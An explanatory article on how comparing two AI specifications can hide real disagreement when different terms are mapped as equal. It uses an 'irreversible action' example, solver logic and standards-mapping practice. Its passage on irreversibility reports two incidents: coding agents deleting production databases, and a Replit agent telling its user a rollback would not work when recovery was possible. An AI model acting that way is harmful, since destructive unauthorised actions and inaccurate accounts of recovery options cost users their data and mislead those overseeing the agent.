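# Over-eager predicate mapping that hides real disagreement between specifications

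## What happens when two different terms are treated as one?

A specification for an AI system is a text or a set of formulas that states which actions the system must, may or must not take. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a well-known example, built around a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Other specifications are a page of house rules or a few lines of code. A hospital may compare specifications to check whether the rules built into a vendor's agent match its own. Two teams may also draft the same policy separately and compare the drafts, hoping that any difference will expose a mistake.

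Independent authors rarely define their terms alike, so before comparing the rules of two specifications, a reviewer or program has to decide which terms in one correspond to which terms in the other. Over-eager predicate mapping is the mistake of treating two different terms as equal, usually because they share a name or cover many of the same cases. The reviewer or program can then report that the specifications agree when they differ.

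In logic, a predicate is a term that is true or false of something. For example, "irreversible" is a predicate of actions that is true of sending an email and false of typing a word into an unsaved draft. A predicate's extension is the set of cases it is true of, so two predicates with the same extension sort every case the same way, even if their names differ. A mapping is a claim about how a predicate in one specification relates to a predicate in another, such as that the two are equal or that one is narrower.

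With the mappings in place, the reviewer looks for a distinguishing situation, a possible case where an action gets different verdicts under the two specifications. One such case proves that the specifications differ. If no such case is possible, they are equivalent, so an agent that obeys one also obeys the other.

### "Irreversible" in two specifications

Suppose two specifications, A and B, each contain a single rule, "No irreversible action without approval," and differ only in how their glossaries define "irreversible." In A, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo it, while in B, it is irreversible if the agent itself cannot undo it.

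An agent working in a company's file store is about to delete a file. The agent cannot restore the file afterward, but an administrator can, from last night's backup. Under A the deletion is not irreversible, since somebody can undo it, so the agent may go ahead. Under B it is irreversible, so the agent has to stop and ask.

| Action, without approval | Can the agent undo it? | Can anybody undo it? | Verdict of A | Verdict of B |
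|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a line in a draft that has an undo history | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete a file that only an administrator can restore | No | Yes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Send an email to a customer | No | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |

If the agent can undo an action, then somebody can, so the table has no row for an action that the agent can undo but nobody can. B therefore forbids every action that A forbids, and some others.

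A program that compares the two rules works only with symbols and has no information about backups. Write $I_A$ for "irreversible in A's sense", $I_B$ for "irreversible in B's sense" and $P$ for "approved". A forbids an action when $I_A$ is true and $P$ is false; B forbids it when $I_B$ is true and $P$ is false. Of the eight possible combinations of these values, the verdicts differ in exactly two, both for unapproved actions. The definitions rule out the combination where $I_A$ is true and $I_B$ is false. The other, where $I_A$ is false and $I_B$ is true, is the case of the administrator's file.

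Suppose a reviewer sees the word "irreversible" on both sides and maps the two predicates as equal. Formally, this mapping is a bridge axiom stating that for every action, $I_A$ holds if and only if $I_B$ holds. The program assumes the axiom and discards every combination that breaks it. Four of the eight remain, the verdicts match in all four, and the program reports that A and B are equivalent. Its logic is correct, but the axiom has excluded the file from the search. Because an added mapping can only remove cases from such a search, the mistake biases the result towards agreement. A reviewer without software reaches the same conclusion faster by reading two identical sentences.

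(The example already contains one mapping that is easy to overlook, namely that "approval" means the same in both texts. If any user could give approval under A and only an administrator under B, there would be a second difference.)

A and B are made up, but published papers use the word in similar ways. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for the software that runs AI agents, counts a side effect as irreversible if that software "cannot, alone, restore the prior state". One of its examples is deleting a file from a remote store that the software does not control. This is very close to B. In *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise their work while carrying it out, an action is irreversible if no compensation for it exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive. Having an administrator restore the file from a backup would presumably have a low cost,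 so the same deletion would not be irreversible under this definition. The definition is closer to A but not identical to it, because an action that can be reversed only at prohibitive cost is irreversible in *Revisable by Design* and reversible under A. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) distinguishes exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. It also says that a defensible claim that something can be restored requires the authority to restore it. In the case of the file, the backup exists, but the agent has no authority over it.

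Some deletions do seem to fall between the two definitions. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, a software company that mainly serves car rental firms. The cloud provider at first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backups, but it later restored the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nothing in these reports suggests that the agent could have undone the deletion itself. On that reading, the deletion was irreversible in B's sense but not in A's, although anyone applying A's definition before the data was restored would have wrongly judged it irreversible.

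A case from July 2025 is harder to classify. An agent from the software company Replit wiped a database and told its user, Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data manually, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), and came to suspect that the agent had made up its answer or had not known the recovery options. The deletion was reversible under definition A, but it was reversible under the other definition only if the agent could have performed the recovery itself.

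### Two opposite errors

Equating A's "irreversible" with B's is a false mapping. It produces a hidden disagreement, which is a real difference that the report leaves out. The opposite mistake is to miss a mapping that holds. For example, a third specification, C, might have the rule "no permanent action without approval", where permanent means that nobody can undo the action. A and C are then the same rule in different words. But a program with no mapping between "irreversible" and "permanent" treats the two terms as unrelated, so it will quickly find a supposed difference in an unapproved action that is irreversible but not permanent. This disagreement is spurious because no such action can exist.

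Shaw and Gaines (1989), in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, gave names to the four ways in which terms and concepts can line up. They were working on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement of specialists, and they wanted to draw on several specialists at once without forcing a false consensus on them. Their four cases fit the three specifications:

| | Same concept | Different concepts |
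|---|---|---|
| **Same term** | Consensus: "approval" in A and B, as assumed above | Conflict: "irreversible" in A and B |
| **Different terms** | Correspondence: "irreversible" in A, "permanent" in C | Contrast: "irreversible" in B, "permanent" in C |

The false mapping between A and B makes a conflict look like agreement, while the missed mapping between A and C makes corresponding terms look different. The first error can also occur without a shared name. A reviewer could treat B's "irreversible" and C's "permanent" as synonyms, which would hide the same difference over the administrator's file. A reviewer who distrusts every shared name can also see a conflict where the specifications agree.

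In *Category C5*, part of a taxonomy of inconsistencies between different models of one system, Zaytsev puts both different names for corresponding concepts and one name for non-equivalent concepts under the single heading of terminology divergence. That may be fine for cataloguing defects, but it loses an important distinction in a comparison that ends in a verdict, because an unrecognised synonym makes the specifications look further apart than they are and an unrecognised ambiguity makes them look closer together.

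Shaw and Gaines also had a procedure for telling the four cases apart, and they tried it on geographers who specialised in mapping techniques. The experts first agree on a list of concrete items. Each then makes up their own scales and rates every item on them. Finally, each rates the same items on the other's scales without seeing the other's ratings, and a program compares the numbers. Where two experts use a label the same way, their ratings agree.

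Two geographers rated eleven techniques on twelve scales that the first had devised. Four scales scored above 80 out of 100 for agreement and counted as consensus, five scored below 60 and counted as clear conflicts, and three were uncertain. One of the lowest scores was 47.7, for "requires no model – requires model". The first geographer thought that probability mapping, one of the techniques, requires a model, and the second thought it does not. When the researchers asked about this, they found that the answer depended on what one means by "model".

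The rate of five conflicts in twelve labels can't be generalized, because it comes from one pair of people and the scores were not stable. "Honours data" was a conflict here but a close match, at 86.5, in another comparison from the same study. Shaw and Gaines attributed this to the order in which they had collected and discussed the ratings. Still, these two people were specialists in one narrow field who, by the paper's account, worked very closely together, and they were using a basic word in that field in two senses.

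Shaw and Gaines point out that a list of items only approximates an extension, because a critical item may be missing from it. This limit of the procedure matters for specifications too. If we test "irreversible" in A and B on only the draft and the email, the two definitions agree. The difference shows up only if someone thinks to test the file.

### Why hidden disagreement is harder to notice

*Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context* (Koch, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in conversation. Two researchers, Susan and Fred, are planning regular meetings. Susan proposes to meet "biweekly", meaning every other week. Fred thinks she means twice a week, which is what he wants, so he agrees and books the rooms. They discover the misunderstanding only when Susan fails to appear. In the reverse case, Susan means twice a week and Fred thinks she means every other week,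 which is too seldom for him. He objects, they talk, and there is a fair chance they discover that they wanted the same thing. People who believe they agree have a reason to get on with the work instead of continuing the discussion that might reveal the misunderstanding.

Koch does not conclude that false agreement does more harm overall. That would require figures on how often each kind of misunderstanding occurs and how much harm it does, and he gives none. His argument also assumes that people are cooperative and have few other ways to find out what their partner thinks, but this assumption fits the present case fairly well. A manager who receives the one-line result "A and B are equivalent" and never sees the glossaries is in Fred's position. *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement* (Naess, 2005) had earlier examined what happens when a listener assents to a speaker's sentence.

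*Notes on Disagreement*, an unfinished draft by Klein and Kracht, gives two versions of one conversation. In the first, John claims that peak oil, the year of maximum world production, was 2006. Marcus objects and produces a table in which 2008 is higher. John replies that he counts only conventional oil and that the table includes other liquids, so Marcus learns that they have been using "oil" in two senses. In the second version, Marcus responds to John's claim by agreeing that peak oil certainly did not happen in 2008. This is false according to the table and his own meaning of "oil", but John agrees with it, and neither learns that they are using the word differently.

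The output of a specification comparison is lopsided in the same way. When a program reports a difference, it can show a situation that distinguishes the two specifications. For A and C, that situation is an action that is both irreversible and not permanent. A reviewer who knows the definitions sees that this is impossible and adds the missing mapping, so the error wastes only a little time. When the program reports that A and B are equivalent, it has no such situation to show, and the reviewer would have to question the mapping unprompted.

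Engineers who verify hardware and software met a similar problem long ago. In model checking, a program tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formal requirement. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (2003) notes that such tools can support a negative answer with a counterexample, but most provide no evidence for a positive one. Positive answers were sometimes worthless because the requirement was satisfied vacuously. For example, a system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies the requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, quote a report by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously during the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. That figure describes a different defect and doesn't estimate how often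 mappings are false, but the habit these engineers acquired of suspecting positive answers too also applies to mappings.

Spurious disagreement is still harmful. A reviewer who faces a long list of differences, mostly from unmapped synonyms, has a strong incentive to clear it by mapping terms more freely. "Irreversible" in one specification and "irreversible" in the other would be among the first pairs mapped.

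## Why does a false mapping push a comparison towards agreement?

When a reviewer maps terms more freely to clear a list of differences, the list gets shorter or stays the same, whether the mappings are right or wrong. This follows from how a program searches for differences.

### The comparison as a search for one case

In logic, an interpretation specifies which things each predicate is true of, and a set of formulas is satisfiable if at least one interpretation makes them all true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that looks for such an interpretation or proves that none exists. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a paper on translating ordinary text into logic, checks whether two formulas are equivalent by giving a solver the claim that they differ. If no interpretation satisfies that claim, the formulas are equivalent.

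The same method works for specifications. Write $F_A(x)$ for the condition under which A forbids an action $x$, and $F_B(x)$ for the condition under which B does. In the example of "irreversible", $F_A(x)$ is $I_A(x) \land \lnot P(x)$, meaning that the action is irreversible in A's sense and nobody has approved it. The claim that the specifications differ is then

$$D:\quad \exists x\,\bigl[(F_A(x)\land\lnot F_B(x))\lor(\lnot F_A(x)\land F_B(x))\bigr]$$

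In words, there is an action that one specification forbids and the other does not. Let $K$ be the set of formulas that the specifications themselves state about their terms, and let $M$ be the set of bridge axioms. The program asks whether $K$, $M$ and $D$ can all be true together. If they can, the solver's interpretation contains a distinguishing situation. If they can't, the program reports that A and B are equivalent. (Rules that require actions need a second formula of the same kind.)

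*Cedar* (2024) gives a good example of a useful "yes". Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application, and its analysis tool can compare two versions of a set of rules. In the paper's example, a to-do-list application, interns may not create lists. After a rewrite of the rules, the solver finds a request that only the old version allows, in which Aaron, an intern, asks for the lists he owns. The new rule barred interns from seeing their own lists as well as from creating new ones.

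Both versions of the Cedar rules use the same vocabulary, so $M$ is empty and cannot be wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* also fixes one vocabulary in advance for each subject area. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) recommends doing so when comparing the meanings of formulas directly, because reliable methods for matching symbols across vocabularies are lacking. But only people who control the vocabulary from the start can do this. When independent authors have already chosen their own terms, somebody has to write $M$.

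### Why an added mapping cannot create a difference

Suppose that neither specification changes, so $K$ and $D$ stay the same, and that the reviewer adds one more bridge axiom, $b$, to $M$.

Let $S(M)$ be the set of interpretations that make $D$ and every formula in $K$ and $M$ true. These are the interpretations in which the specifications differ, so the program reports a difference exactly when $S(M)$ is nonempty.

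To belong to $S(M \cup \{b\})$, an interpretation must make all of those formulas true and also make $b$ true. Therefore

$$S(M \cup \{b\}) = \{\,s \in S(M) : b \text{ is true in } s\,\} \subseteq S(M)$$

Adding the axiom $b$ can only remove interpretations, so it may remove situations that distinguish the specifications but can't create new ones. Repeating the step extends this result to any number of added axioms. The verdict can therefore change from "different" to "equivalent", but never the reverse.

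This is a special case of monotony, the general property of logic that extra premises never cancel a conclusion. Euzenat (2014), in *The category of networks of ontologies*, applies it to ontologies, which are formal vocabularies with axioms about how their terms relate. He considers pairs of interpretations, one for each of two ontologies, and keeps only the pairs that satisfy every mapping between the ontologies. If $p$ and $p'$ are mapped as equal, for example, he keeps a pair only if both predicates have the same extension. Adding mappings can only rule out pairs, so whatever follows from a set of mappings also follows from any larger set, and one conclusion that can follow is that A and B are equivalent.

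The proof holds whether or not $b$ is correct. Unlike a correct mapping, which removes only impossible cases, a false one also removes cases that could occur, and the solver cannot distinguish the two mappings.

In the running example, the two combinations that distinguish A from B are the administrator's file and an impossible one. What remains of them depends on which mapping the reviewer adds:

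| Mapping between the two senses | Administrator's file | Impossible combination | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Remains | Remains | Different |
| A's sense is narrower (correct) | Remains | Removed | Different |
| A's sense is broader (false) | Removed | Remains | Different |
| The senses are equal (false) | Removed | Removed | Equivalent |

In the third row, the verdict "different" is right, but the only evidence for it is a case that cannot happen. A reviewer who notices this might rule the case out by adding the correct axiom that whatever is irreversible in A's sense is irreversible in B's. Together with the false axiom already in place, this correction makes the two senses equal and changes the verdict to "equivalent", which is wrong.

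A false mapping does not always change the verdict. If A and B also differed over who may give approval, equating the two senses of "irreversible" would hide that difference in meaning, but the verdict would still be "different" because of the approval rule. Someone who then fixed the approval rule would wrongly believe that the specifications matched.

The proof depends on ordinary logic, in which anything the axioms leave open counts as possible. Some rule engines instead treat whatever they can't derive as false. Suppose A forbids opening sensitive files, B forbids nothing, and B's glossary lists the payroll file as confidential. Without a mapping, such an engine can't derive that the payroll file is sensitive, so it allows the agent to open the file under both specifications and finds no difference. Once a reviewer equates "sensitive" with "confidential", the engine derives that A forbids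 opening the file, and a difference appears. An SMT solver would have reported the difference without the mapping, because the axioms leave open whether the file is sensitive.

### Tools that replace terms

Many tools replace each term in one text with its supposed counterpart in the other and then compare the results, instead of adding bridge axioms. If such a tool picks a wrong counterpart, it also loses the right one. This is equivalent to deleting one axiom and adding another, and the proof covers only additions. A wrong replacement can therefore create a spurious disagreement as well as hide a real one.

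*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of this, although it appears there in support of a different point. The sentence is "Every country located in EU is an EU country". A reference translation says that if $x$ is a country and $x$ is in the EU, then $x$ is an EU country. A language model's translation merges the two conditions into a single predicate, "country-in-the-EU". Both translations are correct. A common measure called the LE score pairs the predicates of the two formulas one to one and reports the share of truth-value combinations on which the formulas agree. Here it pairs "in the EU" with "country-in-the-EU" and leaves "country" without a partner. The formulas agree on seven of eight combinations, so a correct translation scores 0.875.

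Paris fits the eighth combination because it is in the EU but is neither a country nor an EU country. The reference formula is true of Paris because Paris is not a country. The model's formula should also be true, because Paris is not a country-in-the-EU, but the score has replaced that predicate with "in the EU", which makes the formula false. Brunello and colleagues attribute this error to the score treating predicates as independent when their meanings constrain each other, and they see no simple automatic fix. The pairing is also false, since the right counterpart of "country-in-the-EU" is "country and in the EU" taken together. If a solver had both the right mapping and the wrong one as axioms, the spurious difference would vanish, as follows from the proof. But the axioms would then imply that everything in the EU is a country, which would rule out cases like Paris.

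In practice, replacement still tends to raise agreement, because a tool usually starts from terms with no counterpart. In *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs*, Vossel, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2025) had models translate sentences into logic and used a solver to test whether each translation was equivalent to a reference. They then replaced predicates in the translations with similarly spelled ones from the reference and reran the test. The share of equivalent translations rose for every model, and for their best model under standard training it rose from 38.83% to 54.79%.

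Vossel and colleagues take such gains as evidence that models have more trouble reproducing predicate names than capturing the logical structure of a sentence. This is plausible, since a model that writes "HasShell" where the reference has "Shell" has made no real mistake. But the size of the gain is only meaningful if the replaced names meant the same as their replacements, and similar spelling doesn't establish that. "Reversible" and "irreversible" differ by two letters out of twelve, well within the threshold Vossel and colleagues used. If no closer name were available, the procedure would treat these opposites as one predicate. In their survey, Brunello and colleagues call this kind of matching fragile because synonyms can have different names and distinct concepts can share one.

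The LE score has a stronger bias built into it. *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models* (2023), which used the score to train and evaluate a translation model, chooses the pairing of predicates that gives the highest score and calls it the "best" case. For example, rule A might forbid actions that are irreversible and not urgent, while rule B forbids actions that are urgent and not irreversible. If we pair each word with itself, the rules agree on two of the four combinations and score 0.5. If we instead pair A's "irreversible" with B's "urgent" and A's "urgent" with B's "irreversible", the formulas become identical and get the maximum score of 1, so the procedure would choose this pairing.

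Choosing the mapping that maximises agreement is more defensible when both formulas translate the same sentence, because there is good reason to expect that they were meant to be equivalent. Independent specifications are compared to find out whether they agree, so choosing the mapping this way presupposes the result.

### Agreement about things that cannot exist

The case of Paris is a small example of a general problem. False mappings can remove so many cases that a predicate is no longer true of anything, and then any two rules about it agree.

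Suppose A covers an agent that runs a company's social media accounts. In A's glossary, posts are public and no post is an internal message. B covers an agent on the staff message board, where a post is a kind of internal message. A forbids its agent to post, and B allows it. A reviewer sees "post" and "internal message" in both glossaries and treats each term as having the same meaning in both.

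The solver can find a difference only if some action counts as a post, since the specifications treat everything else alike. Under A's glossary, a post is not an internal message in A's sense. The mapping for "post" makes it a post in B's sense too, so B's glossary makes it an internal message in B's sense. The mapping for "internal message" then makes it an internal message in A's sense, which contradicts A's glossary. No interpretation can therefore contain a post, so the program reports that a rule forbidding posts and a rule allowing them are equivalent.

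This agreement is vacuous, like the worthless passes in hardware verification. The verdict would stay the same whatever the rules about posts were, even if A required two signatures for every post and B required ten posts an hour.

Neither mapping causes the problem alone. If the reviewer equates only "post", a post can be an internal message in B's sense but not in A's, so posts remain possible and the solver finds the difference. The same happens if the reviewer equates only "internal message". A reviewer who tests mappings one at a time could therefore pass both.

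Checking the combined formulas for contradictions does not help either, because they are consistent: all of them are true in a world without posts. A contradiction would arise only if one of the specifications also stated that some post exists. No interpretation would then remain, and the solver would report any two specifications as equivalent.

This particular conflict arises only if a glossary says that some terms exclude each other. *Ontology alignment repair through modularization and confidence-based heuristics* (2013) examined mappings that automatic systems had produced between large biomedical vocabularies, and found that such exclusions caused most of the cases in which mappings left a class without possible members. Careful authors are probably more exposed to the problem, since they are more likely to write down that public posts are not internal messages. If A's glossary had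 left this out, posts would have remained possible and the solver would have found the difference.

Rovai (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, turned 13 approximate matches between two British data standards into equalities. The combined standards remained consistent, but 100 more classes, including "witness" and "accused", could no longer have any members.

### How equality spreads

Equality is transitive, so if $P$ equals $Q$ and $Q$ equals $R$, then $P$ equals $R$. A set of mappings can therefore imply equalities that nobody wrote down or checked.

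A false mapping can push a comparison towards agreement even with only two specifications. Suppose B requires approval for "irreversible" actions and forbids "unrecoverable" ones outright. A has only "irreversible", and a reviewer maps it to both of B's terms because both seem close enough. Together, the two mappings imply that "irreversible" and "unrecoverable" are equivalent within B, so the comparison ignores B's distinction between them.

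The damage from a false mapping grows with the number of terms that correct mappings have already joined. If five terms share one extension and another five share a different one, a single false equality between the two groups makes every term in the first equal to every term in the second. This produces 25 false equalities, although the reviewer wrote only one. In general, a false link between groups of $m$ and $n$ terms produces $m \times n$ false equalities.

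Chains are especially likely when people compare specifications by mapping each one to a shared reference vocabulary. This saves work, since ten specifications need only ten sets of mappings, while comparing every pair directly needs 45. But if two different terms are mapped to the same reference entry, the comparison treats them as equal.

Sowiński, Wasielewska-Michniewska and colleagues (2022), in *Ontology Reuse*, found this on a large scale in the Computer Science Ontology, an automatically generated vocabulary of 14,290 research topics. The ontology links its topics to entries in outside knowledge bases, such as DBpedia and Wikidata, with the relation owl:sameAs. This relation means identity, so it is transitive and holds in both directions. If two topics link to the same outside entry, a program may conclude that they are the same topic. "Malicious software" and "malware detection"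 were such a pair, although one is a kind of program and the other is the work of finding it.

To count these cases, Sowiński and colleagues had a reasoning program draw every conclusion that followed from the links. They found 7,457 pairs of topics that came out as identical although the ontology did not group them as synonyms. These pairs involved 3,250 topics, about 23% of the total. The count takes the ontology's own synonym groups as the standard, but some of those groups are also wrong. Reviewers in the same study judged 84 of 115 suspicious groups to be incorrect. So 7,457 may not be the exact number of false equalities, but the result strongly suggests a serious problem with the links.

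Sowiński and colleagues contrast this with BioPortal, a repository of biomedical ontologies. For mappings an algorithm makes by comparing names, BioPortal uses a weaker relation, skos:closeMatch. This relation is not transitive, which makes sense because small differences can add up over a chain of close matches. If "malicious software" and "malware detection" were each a close match for the same outside entry, we couldn't infer from this how they relate to each other.

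The drawback of a close match is that it rules out no interpretation. A solver given only close matches will therefore report every difference it would have reported without them, including the spurious ones. To remove those, someone still has to decide which close matches are equalities.

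## When do two predicates count as the same?

Before deciding whether two closely matched predicates are equal, a reviewer has to settle what "equal" means. It could mean that the predicates have the same meaning, that they apply to the same things in every possible case even if their meanings differ, or only that they lead to the same verdicts in the cases that the two specifications cover.

### Meaning, extension and verdicts

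A's "irreversible" and C's "permanent" have the same meaning, since both describe an action that nobody can undo. "Equilateral" and "equiangular" have different meanings, because one is about sides and the other about angles, and it takes a proof to show that they apply to the same triangles. A bridge axiom equating them for triangles would still be correct, because it concerns only their extensions.

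The words "every possible case" matter because extensions can coincide by accident. Suppose the company gives its agent full access to the backups, so that the agent can undo anything that anybody can. A's and B's senses of "irreversible" are then true of exactly the same actions, and a reviewer who goes through the agent's past actions will find no difference. Once the company withdraws the access, the two senses no longer apply to the same actions. A reviewer who only cares about a deployment with fixed access could reasonably call them equal, but should then state that assumption in the mapping.

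Predicates with the same meaning can have different extensions when their definition depends on context. Suppose a hospital and a vendor both use B's definition, on which an action is irreversible if the agent itself cannot undo it. If the vendor's agent can restore files and the hospital's agent can't, the same deletion is irreversible only under the hospital's specification. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, use the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between an expression's character, the meaning it keeps in every context, and its content, what it picks out in a particular one. "Tall" has one character, but its content differs between a conversation about philosophers and one about basketball players. "The agent itself" also has one character, but it picks out a different agent in each specification.

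Predicates with different extensions can still lead to the same verdicts. Suppose A and B each have a second rule, "No changes to the file store without approval", and write $G(x)$ for the condition under which this rule forbids an action. The conditions under which A and B forbid an action are now

$$F_A = (I_A \land \lnot P)\lor G, \qquad F_B = (I_B \land \lnot P)\lor G$$

The verdicts differ on an action only if $I_A$ and $I_B$ differ, nobody has approved the action, and $G$ doesn't forbid it. The administrator's file no longer meets these conditions, because both specifications now forbid the unapproved deletion. If the file store is the only place where somebody else can undo what the agent can't, A and B are equivalent. A reviewer who equates the two senses of "irreversible" would then correctly conclude that A and B are equivalent, even though the two senses are different.

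The mapping is harmless only in this comparison. If a later version of B drops the rule about the file store, the false axiom will hide a real difference. The same happens if both specifications gain a rule requiring the agent to log every irreversible action, since B would then require a log entry for an approved deletion and A would not. So it would be a mistake to record the mapping as an equality and reuse it.

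### Relations and the reasons for them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a system for recording how items in different documents relate. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, wrote it for experts who map requirements between cybersecurity and privacy documents. They point out that many existing mappings only indicate that two items are related, so users have to read both documents to find out how. One of their remedies is a choice of five relations taken from set theory, which also work for predicates:

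| Relation of the first to the second | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | The second contains everything in the first, and more | "Irreversible" in A and in B |
| Superset of | The first contains everything in the second, and more | "Irreversible" in B and in A |
| Equal | They are the same, though perhaps in different words | "Irreversible" in A and "permanent" in C |
| Intersects with | They overlap, and each contains something the other lacks | "Irreversible" in A and "urgent" |
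| No relationship | They do not overlap | "Reversible" and "irreversible" in A |

The expert also has to give one of three rationales for the relation. The rationale is syntactic if the expert compared the wording word for word, semantic if they compared the meanings, which takes some interpretation, and functional if they compared the results of carrying out the two items. Scarfone and colleagues insist that the relation and the rationale belong together, showing why with two nearly identical controls, one from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and one from its Privacy Framework.

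Both controls require an organisation to issue, manage, verify, revoke and audit identities and credentials. The first covers authorized "devices, users and processes", and the second covers authorized "individuals, processes, and devices". Syntactically, the controls intersect, because they share most of their words but each contains one that the other lacks. Semantically, they are equal if "users" in the first framework means the same as "individuals" in the second. If users are only some of the individuals, the first control is a subset of the second.

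A patient may have permission to get her test results by telephone without having an account on any system. If "users" means people with accounts, she is an authorized individual but not a user, and only the privacy control covers her. If "users" also includes a login shared by the whole night shift, which is not an individual, then each control covers something the other leaves out, and they intersect semantically too. But if an organisation gives every authorized person a separate login and allows no shared logins, the two controls would lead to the same practice there, so a functional rationale could support "equal" even if the words differ in meaning.

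NIST's published mapping lists this pair as equal with a semantic rationale, so anyone who relies on that entry also relies on the judgement that "users" and "individuals" mean the same in the two frameworks. Among four of the mapping's entries that Scarfone and colleagues reproduce, one has a syntactic rationale, one has a semantic rationale and two have functional rationales. It would therefore be misleading to count the "equal" entries in such a mapping and report the total as a degree of agreement.

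The rules of A and B are equal under a syntactic rationale because they consist of the same five words. Under a semantic rationale, A's rule is a subset of B's, if we treat each rule as the set of actions it forbids. Under a functional rationale, whether the rules are equal depends on the deployment and on the other rules, as the file store example showed.

A second NIST mapping style suits this problem less well. It labels two items "identical" if they use exactly the same wording and "equivalent" if they have the same meaning in different wording. It has no separate label for items with the same wording but different meanings, so the rules of A and B count as "identical". Scarfone and colleagues also give a table for automatically converting mappings from the set-theory style, which changes "equal" to "equivalent". Converting the syntactic "equal" for A and B would therefore describe the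 rules as having the same meaning in different wording, and both parts of that description are false. The guide warns that the context of the original mapping can affect how to convert it, but a program that reads only the relation would not take that context into account.

### What a one-way mapping permits

When one predicate is narrower than the other, the reviewer can still draw useful conclusions without calling them equal. Many prohibitions have a trigger $T$, which brings an action under the rule, and an exception $E$, which lets it out again:

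$$F(x) = T(x) \land \lnot E(x)$$

In "No irreversible action without approval", the trigger is that the action is irreversible and the exception is that somebody has approved it.

Suppose prohibitions A and B have the same exceptions, but A's trigger is narrower. Then B forbids everything that A forbids, because any action that A forbids meets both triggers and falls outside the shared exceptions.

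Now suppose that A and B have the same trigger but A's exception is narrower. Any action that B forbids meets the trigger and falls outside B's exception. It therefore also falls outside A's exception, so A forbids it too.

If A has both the narrower trigger and the narrower exception, the trigger makes A forbid less than B and the exception makes it forbid more. Suppose only an administrator can give approval under A, while any user can under B. B forbids the agent to delete the administrator's file without approval, and A allows it. But if an ordinary user approves an email to a customer, A forbids the agent to send it and B allows it, so neither specification contains the other.

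| A's trigger, compared with B's | A's exception, compared with B's | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | The same | B forbids everything that A forbids |
| The same | Narrower | A forbids everything that B forbids |
| Narrower | Broader | B forbids everything that A forbids |
| Narrower | Narrower | Nothing, without looking at cases |

B is strictly stricter than A if it forbids everything A forbids and also forbids some action that A doesn't, such as deleting the administrator's file. This is the right verdict in the original example. A solver can reach it if the reviewer replaces the false equality with the correct one-way axiom and the program tests the two halves of the formula $D$ separately. One test then finds no interpretation in which A forbids an action that B allows, and the other finds an interpretation in which B forbids an action that A allows.

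For many purposes this verdict is as good as equivalence. A hospital whose own rule is A can accept an agent that obeys B, because the agent will never do anything that A forbids. A hospital whose rule is B can't accept an agent built to A. (This covers prohibitions only. If the hospital also requires its agent to delete expired records by midnight, an agent that waits for approval may miss the deadline.)

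Longer rules need more care, because each "unless" or "except" reverses the effect of narrowing a definition. In the rule "Do not share a patient's data, except with the patient's consent, unless the patient is a minor", "minor" appears in an exception to an exception. It therefore behaves like a trigger, and a narrower definition of it cannot make the rule forbid more.

The same predicate can also be a trigger in one rule and an exception in another. Suppose A and B both add "Do not postpone a task unless its next step is irreversible". B's broader sense of "irreversible" makes its approval rule stricter but this rule more lenient. If the next step is to delete the administrator's file, B forbids the deletion without approval but lets the agent postpone the task, while A allows the deletion without approval but forbids postponing the task. So a reviewer can't tell which specification is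 stricter without checking every rule that uses the predicate.

### What has to match besides the term

Two rules can differ even when their predicates are correctly treated as equal. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) list what else can vary. They studied language models that act as safety judges, which read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decide whether the behaviour was safe. They wanted to know whether rewording a policy without changing its content changes a judge's verdict, so they first had to establish that the content was the same.

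For this they had three people compare each rewrite with the original on six dimensions. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that it preserved all six. The table applies the dimensions to the rule about irreversible actions, with invented examples:

| Dimension | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic force (how binding the rule is) | The agent must not do it | The agent should avoid it |
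| Scope | All of the agent's actions | Only actions on company systems |
| Exceptions | Approval | Approval or an emergency |
| Burden of proof | The agent has to show that somebody can undo the action | An objector has to show that nobody can |
| Default rule | In doubt, stop | In doubt, go ahead |
| Risk threshold | Any chance that nobody can undo it | A substantial chance |

The last three rows cover situations in which nobody knows whether the predicate applies. They show that predicates with the same extension can still lead to different verdicts. For example, an agent may not know whether last night's backup finished. If A tells the agent to stop when in doubt and C tells it to go ahead, it gets different instructions about the same file, even though A's "irreversible" is correctly mapped to C's "permanent".

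A formal comparison can lose some of these differences before any predicates are mapped. If someone translates both "must not" and "should avoid" as "forbids", the formulas no longer contain the difference in force, so no solver can find it.

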